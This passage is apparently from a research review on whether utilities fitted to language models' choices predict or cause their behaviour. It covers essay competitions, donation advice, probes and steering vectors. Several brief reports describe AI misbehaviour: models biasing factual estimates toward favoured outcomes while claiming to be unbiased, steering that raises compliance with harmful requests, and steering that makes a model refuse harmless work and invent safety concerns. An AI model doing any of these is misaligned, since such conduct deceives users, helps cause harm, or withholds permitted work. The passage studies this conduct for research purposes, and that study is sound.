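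Small utility gaps do not seem to explain the lack of effect. The high-utility side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps and 49.6% in the tenth with the narrowest, but the win rate did not rise steadily between them and there was no significant trend. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a high-utility outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none.

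A small effect is still possible. The interval for the main comparison includes advantages of up to 3.6 percentage points, and more than half of the pairs ended in a tie. Three of the four lists are about saving lives, so even their low-ranked outcomes are mostly good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand. For these lists, the experiment compares a strong reason to write well with a weaker one. The policy list contains outcomes that models rank as very bad, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, but wider utility gaps had no significant effect there either.

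Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that they don't simply ignore the sponsor's promise. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training and doesn't show that fitted utilities predict effort.

These results concern how well a model writes, not which action it chooses. In the competition, a model can bring about the outcome only by writing better. Suppose the same model runs a relief fund and has to decide which of two countries receives a shipment of medicine. That decision is much more like the questionnaire than an essay is, and the fitted utilities might predict it well. Zhou and Ackerman also found no stable advantage in some additional tests with constrained decisions, but they scored those tests for correctness.

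They conclude that coherent preferences in a questionnaire shouldn't count as evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere. The writing tasks support the conclusion about motivation well. The conclusion about behaviour elsewhere is a sensible warning against assuming an effect, but the preference rankings of Slama and colleagues did predict donation advice.

### Accuracy, refusals and persistence

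Slama and colleagues also tested for effects on task performance and found little. A simulated user promised to donate $1,000 in prize money to a named entity if the model correctly answered a question from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked highly, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant relationship.

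Even in the clearest case, a model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. The rank correlation between accuracy and preference was still 0.64, because rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. On longer tasks that required tools, including hacking exercises, Slama and colleagues found no significant differences between each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities. They caution that these tests were too small to detect a weak effect.

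The preference rankings predicted refusals to give donation advice much better. In the earlier tests, Slama and colleagues had reduced refusals by supplying the opening words of the model's reply or telling it how to begin. When they did neither, all five models refused more often for entities they ranked lower, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Refusals to answer the reading questions followed no common pattern. One model refused more often for entities it ranked low, another for those it ranked high, a third showed no significant effect, and two never refused.

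The refusals also matter for how researchers fit utilities. Researchers can safely discard refusals before fitting if the refusals are unrelated to the outcomes in question. But if a model refuses more often when both options rank low in its preferences, as with the donations, discarding refusals leaves a skewed sample of its responses.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like $10 to go to that recipient. The correlation between the rating and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

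These figures come from few recipients. Gemini's 850 runs, at 50 per recipient, cover only seventeen. A correlation across seventeen recipients has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so Gemini's result is only suggestive. As with the leisure activities, the predictor was a direct rating, not a fitted utility.

One of the seventeen options was to let the model choose the recipient. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini tried hardest when given this choice, even though they chose recipients that Betley and colleagues had also tested by name. Having the choice seems to have made these two models more persistent, which a utility function over who gets the money can't explain.

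Betley and colleagues also found that a model's factual estimates can depend on the consequences attached to them. They asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, while an estimate on the other side would benefit a bad one. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude models often insisted they were being unbiased while revising their figures to reach that side. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from these shifts, so the experiment doesn't test whether fitted utilities could have predicted them.

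Preferences may show up mainly when a model chooses between responses it could give equally easily. It can recommend either charity, put the number of spots at 36 million or 41 million, and retry a payment or stop. To write a better essay, however, it has to improve the work itself. This would explain why preferences predict advice so well but writing quality so badly. The explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and measures of preference, and none used a single fit to predict behaviour in all of these tests.

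### What predictive success allows without a rationale

If a fitted utility function has high held-out accuracy, a researcher can claim that it predicts which of two outcomes the model will usually pick, for new pairs from the same list in the same prompt. The researcher can claim this without giving a reason to accept the function's simplifications. A company that needs only such predictions doesn't need that reason either, since its ideal is MAXOUT, or accurate output. If the function also predicts the model's donation advice, the researcher can extend the claim to that advice. Extending it to the quality of the model's essays would require a separate test or a reason to expect the same success.

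Saying that "GPT-4o values x above y" usually implies that the ranking will matter in situations nobody has tested, such as when GPT-4o works as an agent with a budget. Justifying this requires explaining why the factors missing from the fit won't spoil its predictions there, and GPT-4o's held-out score of 92.0% doesn't explain that.

This is because the missing factors hardly vary in a held-out test. The new pairs come with the same instructions as the old ones, no earlier conversation and no assigned persona. The fit for GPT-4o would score 92.0% whether a long conversation completely changed the model's ranking or had no effect on it, because none of the fitted or held-out choices followed one.

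For the same reason, the score can't distinguish between Galilean, minimalist and multiple-model idealisation. Researchers with any of these justifications can use the same fitted function for ordinary conversations, so they make the same predictions for the held-out pairs and get the same score. A low score would count against all three.

Tests that differ more from the questionnaire can partly distinguish the Galilean and minimalist interpretations, because they vary some of the factors the fit leaves out. The writing experiment is evidence against the minimalist claim that fitted utilities are a main cause of how well a model writes, but not against a Galilean approach that aims only to approximate the model's choices between outcomes.

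## Can the simplifications in a utility fit be removed step by step?

Researchers can defend a utility fit as a Galilean idealisation only if they have some way of correcting its distortions. The philosopher Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) gave the standard account of how scientists make such corrections. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom.

### Adding the complexities back

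In Bohr's model, an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves, which would require the nucleus to be infinitely heavy. The electron obeys Newton's mechanics, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter slightly. Physicists knew both assumptions were false. Even so, the model predicted correctly to three figures the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

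Physicists could then relax the assumptions one at a time. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so it moves a little, and allowing for this changes the predicted energies by about 0.05%. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity and predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, where what looks like one line is really several very close together. For electrons much slower than light, his version gives the same results as Bohr's.

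McMullin wrote that "the model can be improved by gradually adding back the complexities". In the model of the hydrogen atom, the size of each correction depended on quantities that physicists had measured elsewhere, such as the mass of the nucleus and the speed of light, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the hydrogen data. Luo and Chua report that McMullin thought a model was suspect if it needed corrections without theoretical backing, however well it predicted.

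### Why correcting a model is rarely a simple reversal

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists often start with a model that is already simple, rather than removing details from a full description that they could later add back. This is true of utility fits, since AI researchers borrowed the Thurstonian model, which Thurstone devised for human judgements, and didn't derive it from a description of GPT-4o. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, do describe it completely. But no weight is labelled "utility", so the weights don't directly show what a utility fit leaves out.

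Knuuttila and Morgan describe four kinds of work that can go into de-idealising a model. Their main illustration is a utility function, which health economists turned into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure of how much good a medical treatment does.

- Recomposing means adding missing causes. How people value a future in poor health varies with their age, nationality and family circumstances, and these factors affect each other. A utility fit with separate terms for persona and option order would assume that a persona never changes a model's habit of answering "A".
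- Reformulating means changing the mathematics. To drop the assumption of independent noise, a researcher would have to estimate up to 14 correlations for every pair that Mazeika and colleagues queried. The researcher could assume that a few shared factors produce all the correlations, but that is another idealisation.
- Concretising means giving an abstract concept a definite content. QALYs run from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and treat equal steps along this scale as equally valuable, which is doubtful near the ends. For a language model, someone has to decide what "cancer has been cured" includes.
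- Situating means adapting the model to a particular use. Before a hospital can use QALYs to compare treatments for kidney disease, it needs survey answers from such patients and the local costs. A fit for a chatbot that advises donors would need choices made under that chatbot's instructions.

They also doubt that models can always be divided into separate assumptions that scientists can correct one by one. Utility fits partly support this doubt. A habit of answering "A" pulls the pooled percentages towards 50%, and the Thurstonian model can account for this only with closer means or larger variances. Correcting for the habit will therefore change the estimated means or variances.

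### Partial checks within a stated range

Luo and Chua agree that nobody can work back to a complete description, but they think scientists only need to show that an idealised model is close to a more realistic one in the respects that matter for their purpose. The more realistic model can have idealisations of its own. Sommerfeld's atom, for instance, still had a nucleus with no internal structure. Showing this closeness justifies the idealised model within a stated range, which scientists can extend later.

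They describe three kinds of check:

- Within a model, scientists add a parameter that the original had implicitly set to zero. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation has a parameter for each, and it approaches the ideal gas law as both go to zero. This shows that the simpler law is safe at low pressure and high temperature.
- Between models, scientists look for the same feature in a more realistic model of a different kind. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them were a by-product of this. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities form under much more general conditions.
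- By measurement, scientists refine a model repeatedly and see whether its predictions get closer to what they observe in a variety of settings. Newton's theory at first predicted only half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut carried the same calculation a step further, and the discrepancy disappeared.

Checking by measurement requires more than one accurate prediction. Luo and Chua look for a history of refinements that reduce the errors, and for a pattern in the remaining errors that shows what to refine next.

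### Correcting for option order

The easiest simplification to remove is the averaging of order effects. Suppose that x is better than y by 0.3, on a scale where their variances sum to 1, and that coming first gives either option a bonus of 1.0. The Thurstonian formula then gives the following chances of choosing x:

x listed first: Φ(0.3 + 1.0) = Φ(1.3) ≈ 90%

x listed second: Φ(0.3 − 1.0) = Φ(−0.7) ≈ 24%

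The average is 57%, so a fit to the pooled answers would estimate a utility gap of about 0.18. Averaging keeps the bias from favouring either option overall, but it also shrinks the estimated gap by about 40%.

The pooled fit ranks the options correctly but distorts the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. A true gap of 2.0 shrinks by only 30%, to about 1.4. If every gap shrank by 40%, nothing would be lost, because the scale of the utilities is a convention.

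A researcher can correct this with one more parameter, b, for the advantage of coming first. The formula becomes Φ(gap + b) when x comes first and Φ(gap − b) when it comes second. In the example, the two percentages correspond to 1.3 and −0.7. The true gap is half their sum, 0.3, and b is half their difference, 1.0.

This is a check within a model, because setting the order bias b to zero gives back the original formula. It needs no new data, since Mazeika and colleagues already present each pair in both orders. Ten answers per order are too few to measure the bias for one pair, but a single b could be fitted across thousands of pairs.

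### Checking the other simplifications

Researchers can also run a within-model check on forced choices by adding an option to decline, like the one in *Social Priors*. If declining had an extremely low utility, the model would never decline, and the choice would again be forced. Researchers can therefore measure how much the option changes the other utilities.

The assumption that utilities stay the same across contexts is harder to remove. A richer fit could let each context shift the utilities, and it would reduce to the single fixed ranking if every shift were zero. Mazeika and colleagues translated and reworded the questions, among other tests, but they didn't test a model that had spent an hour arguing with a user or was managing a budget.

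A small correction may not be enough to account for personas. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders differ too much from those of the simulated Donald Trump to approximate them even roughly. A researcher could legitimately limit the fit to the model's default character, but anyone who uses it must then make sure that the model stays in that character.

Researchers could test the assumptions about noise by fitting both the Thurstonian and the Bradley–Terry model to the same answers and comparing the rankings. Agreement would show that the exact shape of the noise curve hardly matters. This wouldn't be a check in Luo and Chua's sense, because both models assume independent noise and neither is more realistic. A comparison with a model in which similar outcomes share some of their noise would be more informative. That model could account for the choice between $10 and $11, which models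 with independent noise have trouble explaining.

Researchers cannot remove the simplification of describing outcomes in short texts by gradually increasing a parameter. They can add background, such as whether the cure for cancer arrived last year or will arrive tomorrow, and measure how the utilities change. But each longer text describes a new outcome, and no text describes the whole world. At best, researchers can show that further detail stops making a difference for a particular use.

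Errors in existing fits might also show which correction to try next. The fit to GPT-4o mispredicted 8% of held-out choices. If nearly all of these choices were between outcomes of similar utility, ordinary noise would explain the errors. If many involved outcomes for the model itself, such as becoming a fry cook, the fit would probably be missing something about how GPT-4o answers questions about itself.

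### A joint model of preferences and errors

A language model may also choose badly because it plans only one step ahead or repeats its last move. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates such errors together with the model's preferences.

They don't give each outcome its own utility. An outcome consists of X tokens for the language model, Y tokens for another player and an environmental benefit E, and its utility is:

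U = {θm[(1 − θa)X + θaY] − θeq|X − Y| + θenvE} / 10

Here θm is the weight on money, and θa is the share of that weight on the other player's money. θeq measures dislike of inequality, or a taste for it if negative, and θenv is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θm, θeq and θenv add up to 1.

Suppose the language model can keep 10 tokens and leave the other player with nothing, or take 6 and give the other player 8. If it cares only about money (θm = 1) and only about its own (θa = 0), keeping the 10 tokens has a utility of 1.0 and sharing has a utility of 0.6, so keeping them is better. If it cares equally about both players' money (θa = 0.5), the utilities are 0.5 and 0.7, so sharing is better.

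Five behavioural parameters describe how the utilities lead to choices:

- Precision is how strongly choices favour the option with the higher utility.
- Discounting reduces the weight of later rounds.
- One-step planning is the share of decisions that take only the current round into account.
- Repetition bias is a tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it.
- Lapses are random choices that ignore utility altogether.

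With a precision of 5, the language model that gives both players' payoffs equal weight shares 73% of the time. If 10% of its choices are lapses, the rate falls to 71%. None of the parameters represents the order of the options. Only the precision and lapse parameters apply to one-off questions.

Abels and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt described the partner's strategy. Both players received ten new tokens per round.

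- In the public goods game, a contributed token normally benefits the two players by more than one token in total, but the contributor gets back less than one.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, players who contribute too little between them may lose some of the tokens they kept.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock. Returns fall as they take more, and the stock can collapse.

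The elicitation used fifteen tests, ten of them already established for measuring people's preferences. For example, the language model had to divide tokens between itself and another person, or between itself and an environmental cause.

The tests and the games gave very different results for models without a persona. In the tests, all three models gave the other player's money roughly as much weight as their own, but in the games the other player's share of the weight, θa, was close to zero. The environment also had much less weight in the games, and inequality had very little in either setting.

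Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from the tests to predict choices in the final round of each game. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially clear for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they did well at their partner's expense although the predicted split was more even.

This makes it less likely that a better account of errors will make questionnaires predict behaviour. The fit to the tests already allowed for imprecise choices and lapses, and poor planning can't explain the result because the final round has no future to plan for. The models may have valued different things in the games than in the tests, or the wording may have affected their answers. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, and suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the prompt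 presents the outcomes.

The joint model did better within the games. To test it on a wider range of preferences, Abels and colleagues gave the language models personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment. The joint model generally predicted new scenarios better than four simpler benchmarks, including a perfect planner with the preferences stated in the persona's instructions. But no benchmark used only fitted preferences and fitted precision, so the comparisons don't show whether the other four behavioural parameters improve the predictions.

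Parameters fitted to one game also helped to predict another. Without refitting, they usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the perfect planner did, even though the planner had the persona's actual priorities. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. For all three models, parameters from the common-pool dilemma predicted the overall outcomes in the public goods game less accurately than the perfect planner did.

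### Telling preferences from mistakes

A language model may contribute very little in one of these games because it gives little weight to the other player's interests, fails to plan ahead, or heavily discounts the future. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

This is an instance of a general problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a language model always gives away half its tokens, for example, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

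- It wants to share, and its planner always picks the best action.
- It wants the exact opposite, and its planner always picks the worst action.
- It wants nothing, and its planner shares whatever the reward function says.

These explanations predict the same choices in every situation, so observing more choices can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations like the last two can be as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Ruling them out requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from the behaviour alone.

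A milder version of the problem affects the correction for option order. In the earlier example, the model chose x 90% of the time when x came first and 24% when it came second. A bonus of 1.0 for the first option and a utility gap of 0.3 explain these figures. But suppose the model, 66% of the time, picks the first option without considering either outcome, and otherwise follows its utilities. The same figures then imply a gap of 0.57, nearly twice as large.

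More data can separate these two explanations. If the utility gap is 3.0, the model with the bonus chooses x 98% of the time when x comes second, while the model that often ignores the outcomes chooses it 34% of the time. But if a researcher allows the share of unconsidered answers to vary from pair to pair, both explanations fit again.

Abels and colleagues make the necessary assumptions partly through their priors, the probabilities they give to parameter values before seeing the data. The priors favour explanations with few errors. Abels and colleagues also have to fix the scale of the utilities by convention, so they make the weights add up to 1.

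This matters when the conditions affect the errors, but not for predicting more choices under the same conditions. For example, more time to think should make a language model keep its tokens if it gives them away because it plans badly, but should make no difference if it prefers to share.

### Signs that the corrections are working

Adding parameters nearly always makes a utility function match the data used to fit it more closely, so a closer match can't show that a Galilean idealisation is on the right track. The evidence would be better if the corrections had an independent motivation, the utilities converged as researchers added more corrections, and the corrected fit predicted things the original couldn't.

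Correcting for option order is justified independently of the fit, since an outcome's position in the prompt has no bearing on how good it is. Sampling temperature is a stricter test because its effect is known in advance, as the mass of the nucleus was for Bohr's model. A language model scores each possible next word or letter, and these scores are divided by the temperature before one is picked at random. If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, halving the temperature doubles the logarithm of the odds between "A" and "B".

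In a Bradley–Terry fit with a term for option order, halving the temperature should double every utility gap and the order bias, so a gap of 0.3 and a bias of 1.0 should become 0.6 and 2.0. A fit that pools the two orders would estimate the gap at 0.24 before the change and 0.26 after it. If the estimates from the fit with the order term don't double, that fit still has the wrong form.

Suppose that correcting for option order raises an estimated utility gap from 0.18 to 0.30, and that allowing for context then changes it to 0.31. The estimates would seem to be converging, but a change to −0.5 instead would count against the original fit. The estimates of Abels and colleagues don't yet agree across settings. The environmental weight should be 1 for the persona that cares only about the environment, but it averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and only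 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

Failure to converge can also be a reason to abandon a model. Physicists kept refining the Bohr–Sommerfeld model of the atom, but it continued to disagree with experiments. According to the historian Helge Kragh, whom Luo and Chua cite, this was a major reason physicists gave it up, even before Erwin Schrödinger's theory replaced it.

Sommerfeld's correction widened the range of prediction for a time by accounting for the fine structure that Bohr's version had missed. The joint model has partly done the same, because its parameters carry over from one game to another. But the parameters from the elicitation tests don't carry over reliably to the games. To fix this, a correction would have to explain why some language models give another player's money as much weight as their own in a questionnaire but almost none when they play.

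## Does a fitted utility identify a main cause of the model's choices?

Someone who defends a utility fit as a minimalist idealisation does not plan to remove its simplifications. They claim that the fit already contains what matters, so a more detailed one would explain the language model's choices no better. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a claim true. Strevens looks for causes at work inside a system, while Robert Batterman looks for a pattern that holds whatever the system is made of.

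### Causes inside a system and patterns across systems

Strevens starts from a correct causal model of the phenomenon. As the philosopher Collin Rice describes the test in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, a factor is a difference-maker if removing it from that model means the rest no longer implies that the phenomenon occurs. Collisions between gas molecules are not difference-makers for Boyle's law, but the molecules' impacts on the container walls are, because without them there would be no pressure.

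Suppose GPT-4o reliably prefers a 10% fall in global poverty to a kayak. Strevens removes factors from a causal model on paper, but nobody has a correct causal model of GPT-4o, so researchers would have to intervene on GPT-4o itself. They would need to find whatever inside it corresponds to the two utilities, then show that the preference disappears when they remove it and persists when they change things the fit leaves out.

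In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that the explanatory power of some models doesn't come from features they share with real systems. One of Rice's examples is a model of fluids called the lattice gas. Its particles are points that move on a hexagonal grid in only six directions. At each step, every particle moves to the next node, and if the momentum of the particles meeting there adds up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works like this, yet the model reproduces many large-scale patterns of fluid flow.

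Batterman and Rice think it explains those patterns because physicists have a separate argument, from renormalisation, that the details don't matter. Renormalisation repeatedly redescribes a system at larger scales and drops whatever has no effect there. Systems that behave alike on a large scale despite different details belong to the same *universality class*.

Defending a utility fit in this way would require very different systems to make similarly orderly choices, and some reason why their differences don't matter. It would not require anything like a utility inside GPT-4o. Many language models do make orderly choices, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more closely, which they call utility convergence. But they suspect that the models learned similar values from overlapping training data. If so, the resemblance has a shared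 cause and is not evidence that the details are irrelevant. Models trained on very different texts would provide a better test.

Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) objects that Batterman and Rice's account may amount to the view they reject, that a model explains by sharing features with its target. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) replies that Lange misunderstands the purpose of these explanations, because he thinks they relate a model to a particular target system.

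Given this reply, such a defence of a utility fit would at most explain why large language models in general make orderly choices. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4o ranks one outcome above another, or show what to change inside GPT-4o to alter that ranking. Utility control needs a cause of the kind Strevens describes.

### Reading utilities from activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A *probe* is a simple function that researchers train to read some quantity from these activations. For utilities, a linear probe has the form:

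predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Moving the activations in the direction of w raises the predicted utility.

Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict its Thurstonian mean and variance. They then checked how well these predictions accounted for the models' choices. Accuracy was higher in deeper layers and in larger models, where it approached that of an ordinary utility fit. They conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

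Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reports a similar result from Ren and colleagues, who asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. Their probes predicted 82.9% of the choices, and the utility fit predicted 84.6%.

The model reads only one outcome at a time, so the probe can't be detecting the answer to a comparison. But it may be detecting a feature of the text that is only correlated with the model's preferences. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process good and bad news, points out that a model could produce the same signal just by recognising the word "rejected".

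Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found that information can be read from a model's activations long before the layers where it can be shown to affect the model's choices. They studied a model's choices between options described as causing pain or pleasure. A probe could separate pain from pleasure perfectly from the earliest layers, although a baseline based only on the words also did fairly well. They could show an effect on the model's decisions only when they altered activations at late layers.

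### A preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the question so far. It uses Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, whose weights are public, so researchers can inspect and alter their activations.

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They had the models repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the token that marks the end of the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to train the probe, 1,000 to tune it and the remaining 1,000 to test it. The utilities for the test came from a separate run of choices.

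Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe relied only on the content of the tasks by training a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a text into numbers summarising its content. The language models' activations predicted the utilities better than the encoder's output did. The advantage grew when they left a whole topic out of the training data and tested on that topic.

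They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and across such prompts the changes in score correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in behaviour. In another test, they altered one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest or dislike. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the matching task's score changed the most out of 50 tasks.

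Gilg and colleagues also tested the probe with Gemma playing Damien Kross, an evil persona who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics, and supplied a response that carried out each task. When Gemma was an ordinary assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When Gemma was Kross, it scored them 1.15 higher. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 for the assistant and 1.01 for Kross.

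So the probe was reading something that depends on the character, as a preference should. But the difference changed sign only on Gemma, and only when the probe read the activations at the end of the supplied response. At the end of the user's message, and on Qwen, it only shrank towards zero.

Gilg and colleagues then used the probe's direction, which they call the preference vector, for *steering*. While Gemma read the two options, they added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. They scaled the vector to at most 6% of the activations' typical size. At the greatest strength, Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when steered against it and about 99% of the time when steered towards it. Steering with a random direction at the same strength had no effect.

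The same vector also worked on six other characters, among them a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. On average, it moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. If the vector only made Gemma follow its instructions more closely, it would be hard to explain why steering could make Damien Kross choose helpful tasks.

Gilg and colleagues found a very different result on Qwen.

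| Measurement | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between probe and fitted utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, with each topic left out of training in turn | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in the chance of choosing a task when steering switches from against it to for it | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Steering Qwen more strongly didn't increase the effect on its choices. The test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and other steering methods might work on a model with Qwen's design. Still, the direction that revealed the utilities had almost no effect on Qwen's choices, even though the utilities were easier to read in Qwen than in Gemma.

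*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers a possible reason. It compares fourteen directions for each of several pairs of concept and model, such as truthfulness in LLaMA. The effect of steering along a direction was roughly proportional to the cosine of its angle with one particular direction, Δμ. A push along a probe's direction at 60 degrees to Δμ, where the cosine is 0.5, should therefore have about half the effect of an equal push along Δμ. So a probe's direction can predict a quantity well and still work poorly for changing it. The study did not look at preferences between tasks, so applying this explanation to Qwen is a guess.

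### Readable, used, or the main cause

Three findings are easy to confuse here:

- Readable: a probe can predict the fitted utilities from the activations.
- Used: the model's choices depend on whatever the probe reads.
- Main cause: the choices depend mostly on that, and hardly at all on anything the fit leaves out.

There is good evidence that utilities are readable for the outcomes studied by Mazeika and colleagues, the conversations studied by Ren and colleagues, and the tasks used by Gilg and colleagues. The results with the cheese prompts and the evil persona make it unlikely that the probes read only the content of the text.

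There is also fairly good evidence that Gemma uses what the probe reads when it chooses between two tasks. But steering shows only what happens when researchers alter the activations. Similarly, being able to stop a car with the handbrake doesn't show that drivers normally stop that way. To show that Gemma normally chooses by its preference vector, researchers need to know how it chooses when that vector is removed.

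Gilg and colleagues tried this by removing the direction from Gemma's activations at every token. Between 98% and 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even when they removed it at the layer where steering works best. Removing a random direction left between 75% and 96% unchanged. On a simple reading of Strevens's test, the preference vector fails, because Gemma's preferences remain without it.

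However, removing one direction may leave most of the information about utility in place. Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, and the model may represent utilities along many directions at once. When Gilg and colleagues removed the first direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted utilities almost as well for topics in its training data, but much worse for topics left out. A single direction may also be too small a part of the activations to matter, as Gilg and colleagues suggest, but then it is strange that removing a random one changed up to a quarter of the choices.

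A better experiment would remove all the directions from which a probe can read utilities. If Gemma's choices became disorderly while its other abilities stayed intact, that would be strong evidence that utilities are a main cause of those choices. If the choices stayed orderly, the minimalist view would be hard to defend.

Steering also has to change choices in the way the fit predicts. In the Thurstonian model, if raising a task's mean utility by some amount increases its chance of being chosen from 50% to 98%, lowering the mean by the same amount should reduce that chance from 50% to 2%. Steering on a single task had roughly symmetrical effects of this kind when the pair included a harmful task, but not when both tasks were harmless. In harmless pairs, strong negative steering on one task stopped Gemma from choosing it, while positive steering made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose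 it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly and has little room to value them more. That may be right, but the Thurstonian model puts no upper limit on utility.

The vector also affects more than the choice between two tasks. A positive push raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A negative push made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. If the vector represents utility, this is perhaps unsurprising, since a model would be more willing to do a task it now values. But the vector might equally represent something broader, such as readiness to engage with whatever is in the prompt. Williams similarly objects that in research on pleasure and pain in language models, the internal states do affect behaviour, but the experiments don't show what role they play.

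In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the same pair of tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. In a sample of 200 runs, this reversed about 84% of the answers. It still reversed about 75% when they changed the labels from letters to numbers, but only about 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The activations at the end of the message therefore seem to encode both the chosen task and its position.

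This worked at somewhat later layers than steering did. That order is consistent with the model first evaluating the options and then recording a decision, though it doesn't prove that the evaluation produces the decision.

Nobody has yet shown that utilities are the main cause of a language model's choices, even in the best-studied case. The evidence that a model uses them comes from Gemma's choices between tasks, as an assistant or as a character described in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues used probes for outcomes such as a cure for cancer, but they didn't steer with them. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of utilities on the quality of a model's writing. The Gemma findings also may not hold for characters created by further training. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the probe from the ordinary assistant no longer predicted its preferences.

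### Can anyone separate the accurate part of a fit from the false part?

The minimalist reading faces a more general problem. Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that many scientific models can't be divided into an accurate part that explains and false parts that don't affect the explanation.

False assumptions often make the mathematics possible. To derive the ideal gas law, physicists assume that molecules exert no forces on each other and that their velocities are statistically independent. This lets them apply the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent influences approximately follows a normal distribution. Without the false assumptions they would have no derivation, so they can't remove those assumptions and keep an accurate part of it.

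Rice's other reason is that idealisations often distort things that do make a difference. If two variants of a gene have frequencies of 60% and 40%, the Hardy–Weinberg model predicts that 36% of the population will have two copies of the first, 48% one of each, and 16% two copies of the second. The model assumes an infinite population, in which chance has no effect. Chance affects the frequencies in every real population, so biologists can't justify the assumption by saying it distorts only irrelevant factors.

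Rice calls such models *holistic distortions*. He thinks scientists can still use them to explain a real system when the model and the system belong to the same universality class, because the same quantities then depend on each other in both.

The Thurstonian model looks much like one of Rice's examples. It also assumes independence and a normal distribution, and researchers estimate its noise and its utilities together. They can't remove the noise to isolate the utilities, because a ranking without noise can't account for a pair of options on which the language model's choices split 80 to 20.

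Assuming a different kind of noise changes the fitted utilities, and not only their scale. Suppose a language model chooses one option over another 73% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in a second pair. In a Thurstonian fit with equal variances, the utility gap in the second pair is about 3.8 times the gap in the first. In a Bradley–Terry fit, it is about 4.6 times as large. The recorded choices for these two pairs don't show which ratio is right.

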